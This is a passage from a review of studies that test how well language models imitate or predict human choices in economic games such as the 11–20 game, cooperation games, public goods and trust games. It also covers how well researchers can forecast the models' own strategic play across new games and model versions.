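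Centaur helped researchers find a better theory here, much as Fudenberg and Liang's decision trees did. The example also shows that an explicit theory with two free parameters can match Centaur once someone has found it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a more automatic version of this process in which a language model writes explicit cognitive models as code. Without fine-tuning, these programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handmade models.

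### The 11–20 game without a theory

Initial play offers no past choices to use as a shortcut, so Gao, Burtch and colleagues provide a more relevant test in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*. They ran eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on the basic 11–20 game, 1,000 times each, and compared the results with the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students. GPT-4 requested 19 every time, and it did the same in the costless and cycle versions.

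They chose the 11–20 game partly because the models were unlikely to have memorised it. When asked to recite the rules, the models were right in 75% to 100% of attempts for the better-known beauty contest, but almost never for the 11–20 game.

They measured the distance between distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's, and M the average of the two, it is

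JS = ½·KL(P from M) + ½·KL(Q from M)

Its maximum is about 0.69. The table gives some of their results, together with three forecasts calculated here from the students' choices.

| Forecast for the basic game | Divergence from students |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 |
| Centaur | 0.20 |
| Nash equilibrium (calculated) | 0.17 |
| Every number equally likely (calculated) | 0.14 |
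| GPT-4 with access to Arad and Rubinstein's article | 0.13 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model with a tau of 1.5 (calculated) | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the students' choices | 0.01 |

Centaur was much closer to the students than Llama 3 70B, an earlier model of the same size as its base. So training on other experiments probably did help in a new strategic game. But Centaur was still worse than a uniform guess. It requested 17, the students' favourite, in no more than 10% of runs, and it requested 11 more than 10% of the time, compared with 4% of students. (The researchers asked for a number and a reason in a set format, which may not have suited a model trained on transcripts.)

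Other attempts to make the models answer more like people did little. Gao and colleagues had 143 Americans play the game, then gave the language models the players' age, gender, race, income, education, religion and other details. This made the models' answers no more varied or human-like. Telling GPT-4 to act as a human player didn't change its answers, but translating the rules into Chinese moved nearly all its requests from 19 to 20. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly copied them.

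Only three of the dozens of combinations of model and method whose divergences the researchers list beat the uniform guess. These are GPT-4 with the original article, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning on the students' 108 choices, with reasons that the researchers reconstructed from the article. The fine-tuned GPT-4o is the only one whose choices they could not distinguish statistically from the students'. But they didn't try it on any other game, so this shows only that it fits its training data well. The fit was also unstable, as the model's average request moved from 17.4 to 17.9 when they collected its answers again.

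### Cooperation in 121 games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for prompting without a theory. It uses an earlier experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games against random opponents. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. S runs from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which makes 121 games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

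The researchers had three small language models play every game 20 times without assigning them any personality. The next table compares cooperation rates across the games.

| Forecast | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.031 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.065 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.091 |
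| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 0.096 |

Llama predicted people much better than equilibrium did, although it is a far smaller model than Centaur. Qwen's predictions were instead close to equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93. A forecaster without human data couldn't have known which of the three to trust.

Llama's result also depended on how the researchers prompted it and filtered its answers. When they asked for a one-word answer, its choices were almost random. They had it compare the outcomes step by step instead, and used Qwen to reject answers with faulty logic. They chose the prompt wording that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. People also cooperate most in those games, so this selection pushed Llama towards part of the human pattern, even though the researchers didn't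 fit the prompt to human choices directly.

Equilibrium is a weak rival here, because the original experimenters had already described the players with five simple types:

- 20% go for the best possible outcome;
- 21% avoid the worst possible outcome;
- 30% cooperate only if S is at least as large as T, so that they can't end up behind;
- 17% always cooperate;
- 12% follow no clear pattern.

If the last group chooses at random, this mixture implies an average cooperation rate of 47%, close to the observed 48%. The mixture was fitted to the same people, so the match is weak evidence for it. But it is an explicit theory that can forecast cooperation for any values of S and T.

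Cera Palatsi and colleagues extended the ranges of S and T to 0–20, which added 320 games that nobody had played in the experiment. They published Llama's forecasts and preregistered the design of a human test, but they report no human choices in these games. Llama and the mixture of types disagree in some of the new games. If S is 2 and T is 1, all of the first four types cooperate, so the mixture predicts 94% cooperation, but Llama's choices in that corner of the range look almost random. A human experiment there would therefore test Llama against a behavioural theory as well as against equilibrium.

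### First moves and later moves

A language model may also match people's first move in a game but not their later ones. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf had groups of agents from 12 small open-weight models play five kinds of game with published human results. In the public goods game, four players each decide how many of their 20 points to put into a shared pool, and every player receives 0.4 points for each point contributed. People contribute about half at first and less over time.

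In the first round, eight of the 11 language models with enough data contributed close to the human average. By the tenth round none did, and contributions had risen in seven of them. In a simple theoretical model of conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, contributions in the same game fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no language model cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%, but an old reinforcement learning model did, at 42%.

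*Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (Henning and Camerer, 2026) reports a similar difference in markets. People trading an asset with a constant underlying value often push its price to about three times that value before it crashes. Six language models given the same instructions kept prices close to the underlying value.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that the familiar human behaviour was no longer a good strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and both normally get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so accepting anything less is a mistake. Of the 12 models, only the one with special training in reasoning used the right cutoff. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points. Qwen3 32B began to reject offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and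 37, as if applying the limit usually reported for people in the ordinary game.

These altered games are less likely to be in the training data than the originals, and they show how a model can reproduce a known result without responding to the incentives behind it. However, the altered version has no human choices for comparison, and people might make mistakes there too. The models were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

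For the 11–20 game, Bin Tareaf used a distance that accounts for how far apart the numbers are. A uniform guess scores 0.19 on this measure, and eight of the 11 models with a result did worse. Qwen3 32B's close match to the students was therefore an exception, and its result in one game isn't enough to tell whether it would do as well in others.

### Learning about players in one game and predicting another

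Methods that use seed games assume that behaviour in one game contains information about behaviour in the next. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, tested whether language models can extract this information. They gave several recent models the social prediction game, where the players have motives such as greed or risk aversion. The best models predicted the players' actions nearly as accurately as people do. But the models' accuracy did not rise over the rounds, whereas people improve as they work out a player's motive.

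The researchers then moved the same players to the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to check on the other. People can apply what they have learned about a player to this new setting, but the language models could not. The models seem to have a good general idea of what people do but learn little about a particular player. That may be enough to forecast the average choice of a large group. The weakness is more serious if a forecaster wants to show a language model some choices from a new population and have it predict how those people would play a different game.

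### A fair contest

Henning and Camerer think that critics underestimate how quickly these methods improve. They point out that Manning and Horton's theory-guided prompts predicted behaviour well in the same games where Gao and colleagues had found failures, and that the two papers appeared less than three months apart. This is a fair reply to the claim that language models can't imitate people in these games, but it doesn't show that theory is the best way to make them do so, because the two teams never tested their methods on the same new games.

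Manning and Horton and Gao and colleagues both used GPT-4o and the same 108 choices from the basic 11–20 game. Manning and Horton used the choices to weight ten prompts, while Gao and colleagues used them to fine-tune the model. A full comparison would also require running the fine-tuned model on the costless and cycle versions and on the 1,500 sampled games. If the model has only memorised how often students chose each number, it will do about as badly in the two variants as the prompts that always pick one number. But its training examples also contained reasons, so it may have learned to undercut the other player and might adapt to new rules.

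A proper comparison of theory-based prompting and fine-tuning would use one base model with fixed, downloadable weights, so that it can be fine-tuned and doesn't change between runs. Both methods would use the same choices from the same seed games. Researchers would have to write the theory-based prompts before seeing those choices, because adjusting a prompt to the data is another form of fitting. The amount of data should also vary, because a theory has a large natural advantage with 108 choices, while Centaur learned from more than ten million.

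The test would use games drawn at random from a declared family and new human choices that neither side had seen. Random sampling would limit the bias from any games the base model had memorised. Both sides would be scored on the same choices, with the same amount of added randomness, alongside a uniform guess and a numerical theory such as the cognitive hierarchy model with noise.

Testing the fine-tuned model with the theory-grounded prompts added would help to separate the effect of the theory from that of training on human data. If the prompts improved the model's forecasts in new games, the theory would be supplying something that the training data had not. If they made no difference, the model would already have learned from human choices whatever the theory could add for those games.

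## Forecasting how language models themselves play new games

A forecaster may also want to predict how language models themselves play, rather than use them as stand-ins for people. Wang and colleagues studied language models as players when they searched for programs that describe play in rock-paper-scissors, but they covered only that game. For a new game, a forecaster could predict a model's action, the distribution of its choices over many runs, or its earnings against particular opponents.

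These are different targets, as GPT-4's play in the basic 11–20 game shows. GPT-4 requested 19 in every run, so a forecast of 19 with 100% probability gets both the action and the distribution right. The forecast doesn't show how well GPT-4 does, because that depends on its opponents. Against Arad and Rubinstein's students, 6% of whom requested 20, GPT-4 would earn an average of 20.2 shekels, while a player who always requested 17 would earn 23. Against opponents who all request 20, GPT-4 would earn 39.

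In most human data, the distribution of choices reflects differences between people, whereas for a single language model it reflects variation between runs of the same system, which depends partly on the temperature setting.

### Levels of reasoning in one family of models

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Teo also varied the temperature, the numerical compression, the wording of the task and whether the model had instruction training, which gave 360 combinations. The games were a one-shot beauty contest with a target of two-thirds of the average, and a ten-round public goods game.

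If level 0 picks 50 in the beauty contest, levels 1, 2 and 3 pick 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. At the three middle temperatures, four of the six model sizes fell in the expected order, with larger models choosing lower numbers. The 32-billion-parameter model did not fit this pattern and at every temperature chose 44.44, which is 100 multiplied twice by two-thirds. Its estimated level depends on what level 0 is assumed to pick. The model is at level 2 if level 0 picks 100, but between levels 0 and 1 if level 0 picks 50.

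Teo calls the models "static" because they don't revise their play during a repeated game as people do. In the human data, contributions to the public good fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24, depending on model size. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but telling it that a round was the last made no difference at four of the five temperatures. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the category of game instead of working one out from the situation in each round.

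Teo compared models of different sizes in the beauty contest and a public goods game, but did not use a model's level in one game to forecast its choices in the other. In the public goods game, Teo measured how much more a model contributes for each extra token it is told the others contribute, and treated this as the game's equivalent of reasoning depth. The model with 1.5 billion parameters added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, the one with 7 billion added 0.25 to 0.34, and the one with 32 billion added 0.47 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. By this measure, the largest model was the most advanced in the public goods game, but it was one of the least advanced in the beauty contest, so a forecast from one game to the other would have failed for it.

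The measure is also a doubtful substitute for a reasoning level. A contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the contributor, so a selfish player's best response is to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. Matching other players' contributions therefore suggests a preference or a habit rather than a number of reasoning steps.

Depth also varied between games in Zhang and Sarkar's tests, so no single level describes the four models across all four games. The models had to infer an opponent's level from its past choices. Even with the least noisy histories, they chose the right response in 80% to 91% of trials in the modified 11–20 game, but only 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction where losers also pay, and less than 3% in a game where two players make competing demands on a sum of 20.

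*CHBench* (2025) fits level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) warns that such models can fit the choices without identifying the computation behind them. The evidence so far also gives little reason to expect that a level fitted to a language model's play in one game will predict its play in the next.

### Preferences fitted in one game and used in another

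Fitted preferences transfer better than levels. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three two-player games of up to five rounds. These were a public goods game, a game in which both players risked a loss if their joint contributions fell below a threshold, and a game in which they drew on a shared resource that could run out. The prompt stated the rule the partner followed, so the model didn't have to guess what its partner would do.

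The theory gives each outcome a utility, which apart from a constant scale is

U = θ_m · [(1 − θ_a) · X + θ_a · Y] − θ_eq · |X − Y| + θ_env · E

Here X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's and E is an environmental outcome. The θ's set how much weight the model puts on money, how much of that weight goes to the partner's money, and how much weight it puts on inequality and on the environment. Five more parameters set how precisely the model chooses, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it plans only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat itself and how often it chooses at random. Most of these also appear in theories of human behaviour.

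Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. If inequality and the environment don't matter, contributing raises utility when −0.4 · (1 − θ_a) + 0.8 · θ_a is positive, which requires a θ_a above one-third. Abels and colleagues estimated θ_a at about 0.5 for all three models from standard one-shot tests of preferences, but near zero from play in the games. In this example, the first estimate implies generous contributions and the second implies none. In the final rounds of the actual games, where planning can't matter, the models kept more for themselves than the test-based estimates predicted in all three games.

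Abels and colleagues then gave the models 23 personas, such as one that values only its own money. They fitted the parameters for each persona in one game and used them unchanged in another. These forecasts usually predicted the model's action at least as accurately as a benchmark that was given the persona's intended preferences and assumed optimal play. The forecasts also assigned more probability to the actual choices in every comparison, though this was easy because the benchmark assigns almost no probability to any action except the one it predicts. The results for money and environmental outcomes were more mixed. Parameters from the game with the risk of a collective loss transferred best.

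The personas probably make transfer easier, because receiving the same instruction in both games should make a model behave more similarly in them. The transfer comparison leaves out models without a persona, which are harder to forecast.

### Expectations about trust

In the trust game, player A sends some of 10 dollars to player B, the amount triples on the way, and B decides how much to return. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated each language model's prior, meaning the shares it treats as likely before it sees any evidence. Their method, iterated in-context learning, works as follows:

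1. Show the model five past exchanges, generated from a starting share between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Ask what share player B will return in a new exchange.
3. Generate five new exchanges from that answer and show only these to the model.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds.

Each answer combines the evidence with the model's prior. Because only five exchanges pass to the next round, the influence of the starting share fades and the answers settle into a stable distribution. This distribution equals the prior if each answer is drawn at random from the model's posterior. If each answer is instead the model's best estimate, the average still matches the prior's, but the spread is too narrow.

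To turn a prior into a forecast, Yan and colleagues use a Beta distribution, which describes beliefs about a share with two numbers, α and β. After seeing a player return y of n dollars, the expected share is

(α + y) / (α + β + n)

In human trust games, the average share returned is 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. A Beta distribution with this mean and standard deviation has an α of about 6.3 and a β of about 10.7. If an earlier player received 15 dollars and returned 3, using this distribution as the prior gives a predicted share of 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a uniform prior (α = β = 1).

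Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 play as B after seeing one earlier exchange, and compared its choices with forecasts from three priors.

| Prior | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with GPT-4.1's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.161 | 0.794 |
| Human | 0.127 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1's own | 0.119 | 0.823 |

The prior from human data reduced the error in forecasting GPT-4.1's play about four-fifths as much as GPT-4.1's own prior did. But the comparison covers only GPT-4.1, which had the most human-like prior of the 20 models in the study. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns than people give, so the human prior would probably predict their play less well. The forecast also covers only the trust game, so it doesn't show that the prior would help in a different game.

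### Forecasting strength from past results

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, forecast how strong a model is relative to others, without any theory of human behaviour. Their software generates two-player card games with betting, in which each player sees only some of the cards. Twelve language models played 50 of these games in more than 40,000 matches. If y is the number of chips model i gains minus the number model j gains, then

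y = α_i − α_j + error

Here α is a model's strength in chips per game, and the average over all models is zero. The estimates ranged from +0.72 for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Shadarevian and colleagues next generated ten new games and fixed their forecasts before any matches were played. Over 440 matches between ten models, the rank correlation between forecast and observed strength was 0.96 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.99), where 1 would mean an identical order. Compared with the original ranking, seven models kept their places, while Claude Fable 5.1 rose from fifth to third, moving two others down one place each.

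The ranking carried over less well to ten generated card games without betting, where the correlation was 0.83 (0.65 to 0.95). Claude Fable 5.1 rose from fifth to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from fourth to seventh. In six other games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. The correlation was 0.95 when the researchers averaged each model's strength over all six. LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers, had a correlation of 0.72 with the same average. Results from past games therefore contain information about strategic strength that a general ranking lacks.

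These correlations are high partly because the ten models differ widely in ability. Among the five strongest, the published estimates give a rank correlation of 0.7 in the fresh games and 0.3 in the games without betting. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but a forecaster choosing between leading models can reasonably expect a correlation far below 0.96.

A good forecast of how well a model plays can also leave its actions uncertain. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, and the leading models broke even against equilibrium play in those games. Where they could score each decision, 99% of GPT-6 Astra's choices were optimal against the equilibrium. Equilibrium therefore predicts how well the strongest models do in these games, but not how they randomise. In 91% of cases where equilibrium requires a mixture of actions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer to ten identical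 prompts. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different actions in a solved game, both actions were optimal 83% of the time.

A model's strength also depends on its opponents. In one three-card game, Llama 3.3 70B called every time it held a queen, and GPT-6 Astra lost six chips per bluff against it. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, but its estimated strength in that game was −0.95.

### How soon an estimate goes out of date

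*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 well-known games. Scores for coordination and strategic depth were fairly similar across models, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how much several kinds of estimate change with the model version, prompt, game or compression.

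| Estimate | Change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate, OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 50% | 6% | Affonso |
| Cooperation rate, Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3 | 8% | 57% | Affonso |
| Strength in chips per game | GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra | 0.64 | 0.72 | Shadarevian and colleagues |
| Share GPT-4.1 expects B to return | Least to most trusted description of player A | 0.30 | 0.45 | Yan and colleagues |
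| Environmental weight, persona that values only the environment | Shared-resource game to collective-risk game | 0.42 | 0.99 | Abels and colleagues |
| Beauty-contest choice, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters | Four-bit to eight-bit compression | 0.9 | 44.5 | Teo |

One upgrade can change cooperation so much that an old estimate becomes useless. Affonso reports an even larger fall at OpenAI, to 1.5%, but this is from GPT-4o Mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size matters as well as version. Strength changed much less between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the intervals around their estimates overlap.

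The description of models as static may no longer hold for newer systems. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so it responded to the end of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a language model that sometimes corrects a mistaken belief about its opponent during play and then chooses better actions.

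Theories made for people therefore describe language models best when used as formulas whose parameters still need to be estimated. Accounting for noisy choice and concern for another player's payoff can help predict what models do, but parameter values estimated from people are a reasonable guess only for some models in some games. The wording of a prompt can matter too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that every model it tests is averse to risk, but it treats this coherence about economic content as separate from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features.

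A language model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. When Shadarevian and colleagues reran 542 matches with corrected rules, the results of one of seven pairings changed significantly, and they suggest this may be partly because the models had changed since the tournament. Forecasters can handle such changes more easily for language models than for people, because they can rerun the same seed games on each new version and refit the parameters before predicting a new game.
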